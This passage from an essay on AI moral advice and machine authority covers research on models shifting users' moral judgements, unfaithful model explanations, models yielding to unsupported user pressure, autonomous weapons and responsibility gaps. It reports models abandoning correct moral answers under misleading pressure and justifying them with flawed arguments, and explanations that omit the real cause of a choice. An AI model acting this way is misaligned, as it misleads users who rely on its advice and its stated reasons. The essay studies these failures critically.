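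Participants judged the dilemmas alone again two weeks later. The groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations on D and 0.73 on U, so a large part of the change had lasted. Lyu and colleagues believe that people had internalized the models' principles. However, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, and they had discussed each one at some length. Some may have remembered what they had decided about the lifeboat or the crying baby, and new dilemmas would have better tested whether their general outlook had changed.

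A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group who judged the dilemmas without a model. Afterwards everyone rated 11 policies that a local government might introduce, such as compulsory organ donation, gun restrictions and legal assisted dying. None of the conversations had covered these policies. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological version raised people's D scores, which in turn reduced support for ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The utilitarian version had no significant effect of this kind. The researchers had expected this, because two people who both care about consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences will be.

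The evidence about policies is weaker than the evidence about dilemmas. The estimate combines the effect of the conversations on D with the link between D and opposition to a policy. Participants were randomly assigned to models, but differences in D within each group were not random. People with high scores may oppose these policies for other reasons, such as religion, and the estimate of the conversations' influence would then be too high. Participants also only imagined voting.

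The two versions ran on the same underlying model, and each moved people's answers to the dilemmas towards the principles the researchers had chosen for it. If the dilemmas have right answers, at least one version must have persuaded some people to accept wrong ones.

### Whether the reasons explain the choice

People who read a model's reasons usually assume that those reasons led to its choice. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, checked whether the reasons at least fit the choice. They collected more than 600 answers to six dilemmas from 13 models and sorted the reasons on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from avoiding punishment, through respect for law and social order at stage 4, to abstract principles at stages 5 and 6.

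About 86% of the models' answers reached the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of people's. The models' reasons mostly matched their choices, with an association of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-minded reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues placed at a lower stage. The mismatch was smallest in large models with extra training in reasoning. Kasat and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning teaches models to use the language of mature moral reasoning without teaching them to reason that way.

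Kohlberg's scale is an awkward tool for detecting a mismatch between a model's moral reasons and its choices. He sorted reasons into stages, and the same choice can follow from reasons at several of them. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug, and people can defend or condemn the theft by appealing to punishment, law or principle. Someone therefore has to decide which stage a choice given without reasons belongs to. In this study, other language models did the scoring, and no human raters checked it. The study gives some reason to suspect a mismatch, but an answer that forbids using anyone as a means and then recommends pushing the man in Footbridge would be a clearer case.

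Even a perfect match would not prove that the reasons produced the choice. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models chose (A) more often on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for the answer and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Kasat and colleagues cite later work that found similar gaps in newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

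People also give unfaithful explanations. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of the statements on moral questionnaires that people had just filled in, and many participants then defended the opposite of the view they had marked. So an explanation that may be unfaithful doesn't make a model worse than a human adviser, but it is poor evidence of how the model will choose next time.

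Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the critics underrate the models. They tested three leading models on dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points a good answer should cover. When the models discussed the dilemmas, they earned 68% to 72% of the available marks. When they wrote their own checklists, they covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar argue that models, like philosophers, can identify considerations that they leave out of an answer.

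Their result is good evidence that models can list the relevant considerations, though again a language model did the marking. The test may not be demanding, since a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, almost as many as the leading models. A long enough list of standard concerns may score well on nearly any dilemma. Listing considerations also doesn't show that a model uses them to decide. It could name both the five lives and the one man's right not to be killed, and then choose for a reason it didn't list.

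### Giving way to pressure

One such reason is pressure from the user. A good adviser changes its answer when somebody points out a mistake, but not when somebody merely insists. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models by adding a claim, without any argument, that experts or most people favoured one of two answers. Sometimes the claim supported the answer marked correct in a standard set of test questions, and sometimes the other one. The table gives the average share of answers that changed under the most strongly worded claims.

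| Type of question | Wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure | Right answers abandoned under misleading pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

On factual questions, the models changed their answers somewhat more often when users pushed them towards the right answer than towards the wrong one. On moral questions, the direction of the pressure made no difference. If a model got 50 of 100 moral questions right at first, it would end up with about 68 right if users always pushed it towards the right answer, and about 31 if they always pushed it towards the wrong one. Its final score would depend mostly on whether the users asking it for advice were right themselves.

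This comparison is questionable because, before any pressure, the models matched the official moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the official ones, its later changes of answer probably are too, and the two rates will be equal however the model handles pressure. Even GPT-4o scored only 48.6%, which suggests that the two-option format or the official answers may be partly at fault. Kim and Flanigan do not treat those answers as moral truth.

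The equal rates are therefore weak evidence that models cannot tell good moral advice from bad. Still, the models changed more than a third of their moral answers without being given any new reason, which is worrying. They also differed widely. Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o abandoned 13.1% of its correct moral answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2%. All nine models are older, and current ones may change their answers less often.

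When asked to reason step by step on moral questions, the models yielded more often to both helpful and misleading pressure, about 51% of the time in each case. Telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions lowered both rates to about 17%.

Kim and Flanigan also read 500 of the explanations that models gave when they yielded to misleading pressure. On factual questions, about 35% of the explanations reached the correct answer before the model gave the wrong one, a contradiction that a careful reader could have noticed. On moral questions, only 16% did, while in 82% the argument itself was wrong and led to the answer the model was being pressured to give. A test of whether reasons match choices, like the one Kasat and colleagues ran, would tend to count such an explanation as a success, even though pressure had produced both the choice and the argument for it.

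### Better evidence than persuasion

A convincing argument is good evidence only if it is easier to write for a right answer than for a wrong one. Suppose a model writes a convincing argument for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and half of its answers are right. Out of 100 answers, 45 will be right and convincing, and 40 will be wrong and convincing. A reader who finds an answer convincing should be about 53% confident in it (45 out of 85), barely more than the 50% before reading the argument. If the model could write a convincing argument for only 20% of its wrong answers, the figure would be about 82%.

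Nobody has measured these rates for moral advice, and doing so would be hard without known right answers. But the two versions of GPT-4o suggest that a capable model can argue persuasively for conflicting moral positions. Fine-tuning on people's ratings also rewards arguments that people like, whether or not they are sound.

People can check some parts of moral advice against facts. If a model recommends one patient for a ventilator because she is more likely to survive, a hospital can compare the model's past predictions with what happened to patients. The hospital can do this without deciding whether survival is the right criterion, and it should not need to consider how persuasive the prediction sounded.

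Researchers can also test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. Suppose a model recommends giving a kidney to Anna instead of Ben, and its only reason is that she would gain 20 years of life and he would gain ten. If the researchers swap those two numbers and change nothing else, the recommendation should switch to Ben. If they swap only the patients' names or order, the model should still choose whoever would gain 20 years. If it fails either check, its stated reason does not account for its choice, however well written the explanation is. Kasat and colleagues suggest a related test, using dilemmas in which the noblest-sounding answer recommends the wrong action.

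The same case can test how the model handles pressure. A doctor might first tell it that most of her colleagues prefer Ben, which by itself should change little. She might then tell it that Anna's test results belonged to another patient, which should make it reconsider. Kim and Flanigan's experiment included only the first kind of message, so it could not show whether the models respond more to evidence than to pressure.

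These checks come closer to the verification that Arnold and Scheutz wanted, although people must still infer a model's reasoning from its answers. A model could pass all of them and still give expected years of life far too much weight. But the hospital's staff would then have good reason to believe the model was using this criterion, and they could argue about whether to keep it.

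## What could give a machine the authority to decide

A hospital may have no right to let a model choose who gets a ventilator, even if it knows exactly how the model ranks patients and its doctors and patients all find the ranking sensible. Suppose a contractor had installed the ranking without telling anybody. Families who had approved of the results would have good reason to object when they found out, even though the same patients would have got ventilators. A judge, by contrast, has the right to decide a lawsuit even though the losing side seldom accepts her decision.

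Acceptance also changes too easily to support a right to decide. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about the runaway mine train. In one group, 71.1% said it was permissible for a repair robot to divert the train towards a single miner to save four others. In a second group, which was also told that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, 61.8% said it was permissible. The extra detail told people little, since somebody has to program every robot. Most people approved either way, and the statistical evidence for a difference was only moderate (p = 0.029). But if the robot's authority came from approval, mentioning its engineers would reduce that authority.

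Across the whole experiment, 89 people said both that the agent should divert the train and that diverting it was impermissible. Some may have misread a question. Others may have thought that one death is better than several but that nobody present has the right to cause it, a view one can also take of Thomson's bystander.

Consent, public rules and better results are more plausible sources of a machine's authority.

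### A machine matched to its medic

Engineers often try to make people trust an autonomous system by lowering its error rate. That is difficult in battlefield triage, where experts disagree about what counts as an error. DARPA's In the Moment programme therefore tries to give a triage system the priorities of someone its user trusts. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to let an algorithm make a difficult decision, not only advise on it.

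McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe how the programme tests this idea. The researchers first measure how a medic weighs four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far she ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation;
- affiliation focus, or how far she favours patients close to her own unit;
- personal safety, or how far she puts her own safety first when triage is dangerous;
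- search or stay, or how readily she leaves her current patients to look for others.

They then tune a language model to match a target on these attributes. If the medic usually treats members of her own unit first, a system matched to her will tend to do the same. She sees decisions from a matched system, a mismatched one and an untuned baseline, and rates how much she trusts each. The researchers also calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely each system's decisions fit her own answers.

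The tuning worked on all four attributes and with different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the systems differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several. When participants had to delegate to either the matched system or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

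Squaring the correlation of 0.22 gives the share of the variation in trust that it explains, about 5%. This is compatible with the 85%, because people who distrust computers may give every system a low rating and still prefer one to another. Suppose one medic rates the matched system 5 and the baseline 4, while another rates them 2 and 1. Both would choose the matched system, but matching explains only a tenth of the variation in their four ratings. Similarly, participants who read about HealthComp responded to its success rate much more when they had to choose than when they rated it alone.

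The 85% figure also comes from a comparison of two machines. It shows that medics prefer a machine that shares their priorities, but not whether they would delegate to either one if a colleague were available.

Even a medic who gladly let a machine decide would be consenting only for herself, not for her patients. Their lack of consent alone does not rule out the machine, since an unconscious soldier does not choose his medic either. Her authority over him comes from the army that trained and appointed her and from the rules that bind her, and she cannot give a machine more authority than she has.

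One of those rules conflicts with affiliation focus. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another, and the article protects wounded enemies too. A medic who treats a lightly wounded comrade before a prisoner who is bleeding to death breaks this rule. A system matched to her would also break it, and she might trust it more for doing so. Merit focus conflicts with the rule too, because a patient's blame for the fighting is not a medical reason.

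The other two attributes are easier to defend. The article does not specify how much danger a medic must accept, or when she should leave one patient to look for more. Commanders could let medics adjust a system's settings on these questions, while requiring that patients be treated in order of medical need. The medic's consent would then matter, but only within limits that someone else had set.

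### Patients who cannot speak

Consent is a better source of authority when it comes from the person whose life is at stake. McVay and colleagues list support for a patient's advocate among the possible uses of their method, and bioethicists have been developing a similar idea for years. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would use survey data and facts such as the patient's age and sex to estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. To match relatives, the program would need to predict the patient's choice correctly only about two-thirds of the time.

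The program would predict the majority's choice for all similar patients. Suppose a patient called Maria would want a ventilator, but most people like her would refuse one. The program would be wrong about her. Her daughter might make mistakes too, but she could know that Maria was unusual. To address this problem, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 to fine-tune a language model on the patient's own records and writing, such as emails. This could detect unusual views, but Maria would have to give the model access to her messages, and her wishes at 80 might differ from what she wrote at 40.

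The predictor provides evidence about what Maria would want, but even a correct prediction is not consent, so somebody with a right to decide for her has to act on it. A bank that correctly predicted that a customer would lend her brother £1,000 could not transfer the money without her permission.

Maria could give the predictor that right by writing, while she was well, that doctors should follow it unless her daughter objected. This is the strongest case for a machine's authority by consent, because the person who bears the consequences has chosen the machine. If she would rather have her daughter decide, even wrongly, the predictor's accuracy does not give it the right to overrule that choice. Her consent covers only her own treatment, so she cannot authorise a machine to give her the last ventilator when another patient needs it.

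### A law for driverless cars

A car can hit people who never agreed to be near it, and no manufacturer could ask them all. Democracies usually settle conflicts among strangers by making public rules, and Germany has done this for automated driving. In June 2017, a 14-member ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published 20 rules. They included the ban on choosing between victims by personal features and a requirement that the authorities approve automated vehicles only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

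The commission found it harder to decide how much the number of victims should matter. It rejected offsetting victims against each other, but thought that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. The members could not fully agree on what a car should do if several people were already in danger and it could save more or fewer of them. They also doubted that anyone could write an ethically unquestionable rule in advance for true dilemmas between one life and another.

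Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh the people by their personal characteristics. A human supervisor must be able to deactivate the car remotely.

The law forbids a car from using personal characteristics to choose whom to spare, so it may not choose between a child and a pensioner by age. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic, and the law does not expressly settle whether the car should steer towards one person to spare five, though the manufacturer still has to program a response.

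Visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to spare the young, so they would have written a different law. They answered as individuals and had no duty to defend their choices to the people who might be hit. A parliament publishes and debates its proposal, opponents can challenge the result in court, and the next parliament can change it. People who dislike the law therefore have some reason to respect it and a way to fight it. Lawmakers can consult opinion surveys, but a survey cannot replace a vote in parliament.

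Survey results also depend on whose conduct people are asked to judge. Chen and Xie found that 78.7% of one group thought the robot should divert the train, while only 65.3% of another thought the engineers should program it to do so, although the two are the same policy in practice. Chen and Xie suggest that people may hold engineers to stricter standards because, unlike rescuers, engineers have time to think. A designer who wants to follow public opinion would have to choose between these figures, and the survey provides no basis for that choice.

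Public rules also have weaknesses. A majority can treat a minority unfairly, and cars can hit children and foreign visitors, who had no vote on the rules. Courts can correct some of this, as the German court did when it ordered parliament to protect disabled patients. The estimates a car's software makes are harder to regulate by law. A car that detected children less reliably than adults could formally comply with the ban and still endanger them, so regulators would have to test how cars behave as well as read their rules.

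### Authority earned by results

If a machine made fewer deadly mistakes than people, more people would die if we refused to use it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a general account of authority in 1986 that seems to fit this case. On his view, an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by deciding for themselves. A dispatcher who did not know the gradients would have done better to follow a program that took them into account, whether or not he liked it. Raz also recognised that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well.

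The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case of this kind for machines in war. He thinks that they might one day obey the laws of war more often than soldiers do, though not perfectly. In a 2006 US Army survey that he cites, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines in Iraq agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. A robot would feel no fear, anger or desire to avenge dead friends. Arkin also thinks that designers could prevent a robot from interpreting new information to fit earlier assumptions, as the crew of the Vincennes did. His design includes an "ethical governor", a component that blocks an attack unless it satisfies rules drawn from the laws of war.

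Arkin's strongest point is that a robot need not protect itself. The captain of the Vincennes had a crew to protect. An uncrewed ship could wait until it was certain about an approaching plane, unless the plane threatened somebody else, and if waiting was a mistake, the navy would lose only a ship.

Part of his claim is testable in principle, because researchers can check how often a machine mistakes an airliner for a fighter. But the laws of war also forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Deciding whether harm is excessive is a moral judgement, so simply counting errors could not show that a machine does it better than a commander.

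The evidence on safety is also much poorer for autonomous weapons than for self-driving cars. Waymo can compare its taxis' crashes with those of human drivers over millions of miles, but armies publish nothing similar. Enemies will also try to fool a weapon's sensors, which road users generally don't do to a car's. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable. People often want a machine to be several times as safe as a human before they accept it, and with so little evidence nobody could tell whether a weapon met even a modest standard.

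Fewer mistakes per decision may not mean fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 6 out of 100 strikes, and machines in 2. If machines make strikes so cheap and safe for the attacker that a commander orders 500 instead of 100, wrongful strikes rise from 6 to 10.

An excellent record would not by itself give a machine the right to decide. The record can be a strong reason to delegate to the machine, and perhaps a decisive one where the task is mostly factual, but someone with the authority to delegate still has to do so. Similarly, a surgeon's greater skill is a good reason to choose her over your current surgeon, but she may not take over your operation unless you or the hospital chooses her.

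### Who answers for the machine

Many critics think neither consent, law nor results could justify letting a machine decide to kill. In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

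If a human pilot had done this, he would be a war criminal. Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for what the aircraft did. Its programmers could not control or predict everything that a machine making its own choices would do. The commanding officer did not order the attack, and the more freedom the aircraft has to pick its targets, the less its choice can be attributed to him. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths. In 2004, Andreas Matthias had named this problem the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

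The commander has more to answer for than Sparrow allows. If he knows that an aircraft attacks the wrong people in 2% of its missions and sends it anyway, he is responsible for taking that risk, even though he cannot predict which mission will go wrong. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made the related suggestion that weapons could be regulated as bridges are. Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never fail, but regulators can set a tolerable rate of failure and hold people responsible for meeting it.

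This leaves a smaller gap, the cases in which everyone took proper care and the machine still did something terrible. People already face cases where nobody is to blame, as when the boy on the sled slid under Bill's car. But the surrendering soldiers did not die by accident in the same sense, because the software selected them as targets. A relative who asked why would get an account of the software's calculations, but no person would have made the choice. A law can settle who should pay compensation by making the owner or manufacturer liable. It is harder to settle whether the lack of a human decision wrongs the dead or their families.

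Making a human responsible also risks blaming the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. The supervisor that German law requires could end up in this position if she had to watch many cars at once, because she might not have been able to change the decisions she was blamed for.

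### The right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that something would be wrong with letting a machine decide, even if it always chose correctly. They also raised a more familiar worry, that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes go wrong where a person with good judgement would not.

Their main example is a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, but does not care about the people he kills or the justice of the cause. Most of us would prefer an army to send somebody who acted for good moral reasons. If it matters that a soldier kills for the right reasons, and a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all, there is something wrong with sending the machine too.

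The example is less clear than it looks, because we may dislike the sociopath for a different reason: we doubt that he will keep obeying the rules when nobody is watching. That suspicion is hard to set aside, even when a philosopher asks us to. An artillery shell has no reasons either, so we judge the reasons of the people who fired it. Similarly, if an officer chooses a target for a good reason and a machine only guides the missile, the officer's reasons still explain the attack.

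The argument is more convincing when the machine selects the target itself, because the officer may then have no reason for killing that particular person. This seems a real moral problem, but saving enough lives could perhaps outweigh it. If a machine would wrongly kill two people where soldiers would wrongly kill twenty, it would be strange to treat the soldiers' motives as more important than the other eighteen lives.

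### Sparing people the choice

The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher has argued that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome. His 2022 paper concerns tragic choices, in which every option leaves a moral remainder. A doctor in a case like Marcus's may do nothing wrong and still spend years thinking about the patient she did not save. According to Danaher, people can cope with such choices by pretending that the choice was not tragic, accepting responsibility and bearing the emotional burden, or delegating the choice to somebody else. Delegating to another person only moves the burden, but a machine would not feel it.

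Sparing a doctor the choice between two patients is a real benefit, and philosophers who worry about responsibility gaps often neglect it. If both patients have equal claims, blaming the doctor serves little purpose. But a machine need not be intelligent to help her, since a coin would spare her the choice equally well. A more capable machine is useful when the patients' claims differ and must be weighed against each other, but then people are responsible again because they choose the weights.

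Danaher's argument also depends on the choice being unavoidable. A hospital may have too few ventilators because its managers ignored repeated warnings. If a machine chooses who gets the last one, the doctor at the bedside deserves the relief, but the managers do not. They might even find it easier to present the shortage as a tragedy if no person had to choose the patient. Families may also want somebody to explain the decision, so the hospital would still need a person to face them.

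Danaher gives a reason to use machines for some tragic choices. But the people who want to be relieved of a choice cannot be the only ones to decide whether it is tragic, so that question also needs a public rule.

### Two more years of talks

Governments are trying to write such a rule for weapons. On September 5, 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Roughly, these weapons can select targets and use force against them without human intervention. In October, 163 states backed a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on rules. The five votes against it came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

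That support did not produce a treaty. The resolution could only urge states to negotiate, and the talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favour such rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on November 21 the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

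Under this mandate, a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not started negotiating one. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty could still allow a ship to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, within limits.

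Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants a stricter principle, under which no machine would ever have the power to decide whether a person lives. He argues that machines cannot make the complex judgements that international law requires, and that nobody can hold an object accountable. If Arkin is right about future machines, the argument about judgement will weaken over time, so a permanent ban would have to rest mainly on the argument about accountability, which will not weaken.

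Deciding by consensus gives states a strong reason to respect whatever they adopt, since none of them blocked it. It also gives a veto to the countries building autonomous weapons, while the civilians who might be killed have a vote only through their governments. No treaty yet deals specifically with these weapons, so only the general laws of war govern them. Activists told the Associated Press that a few armed drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in conflict zones.
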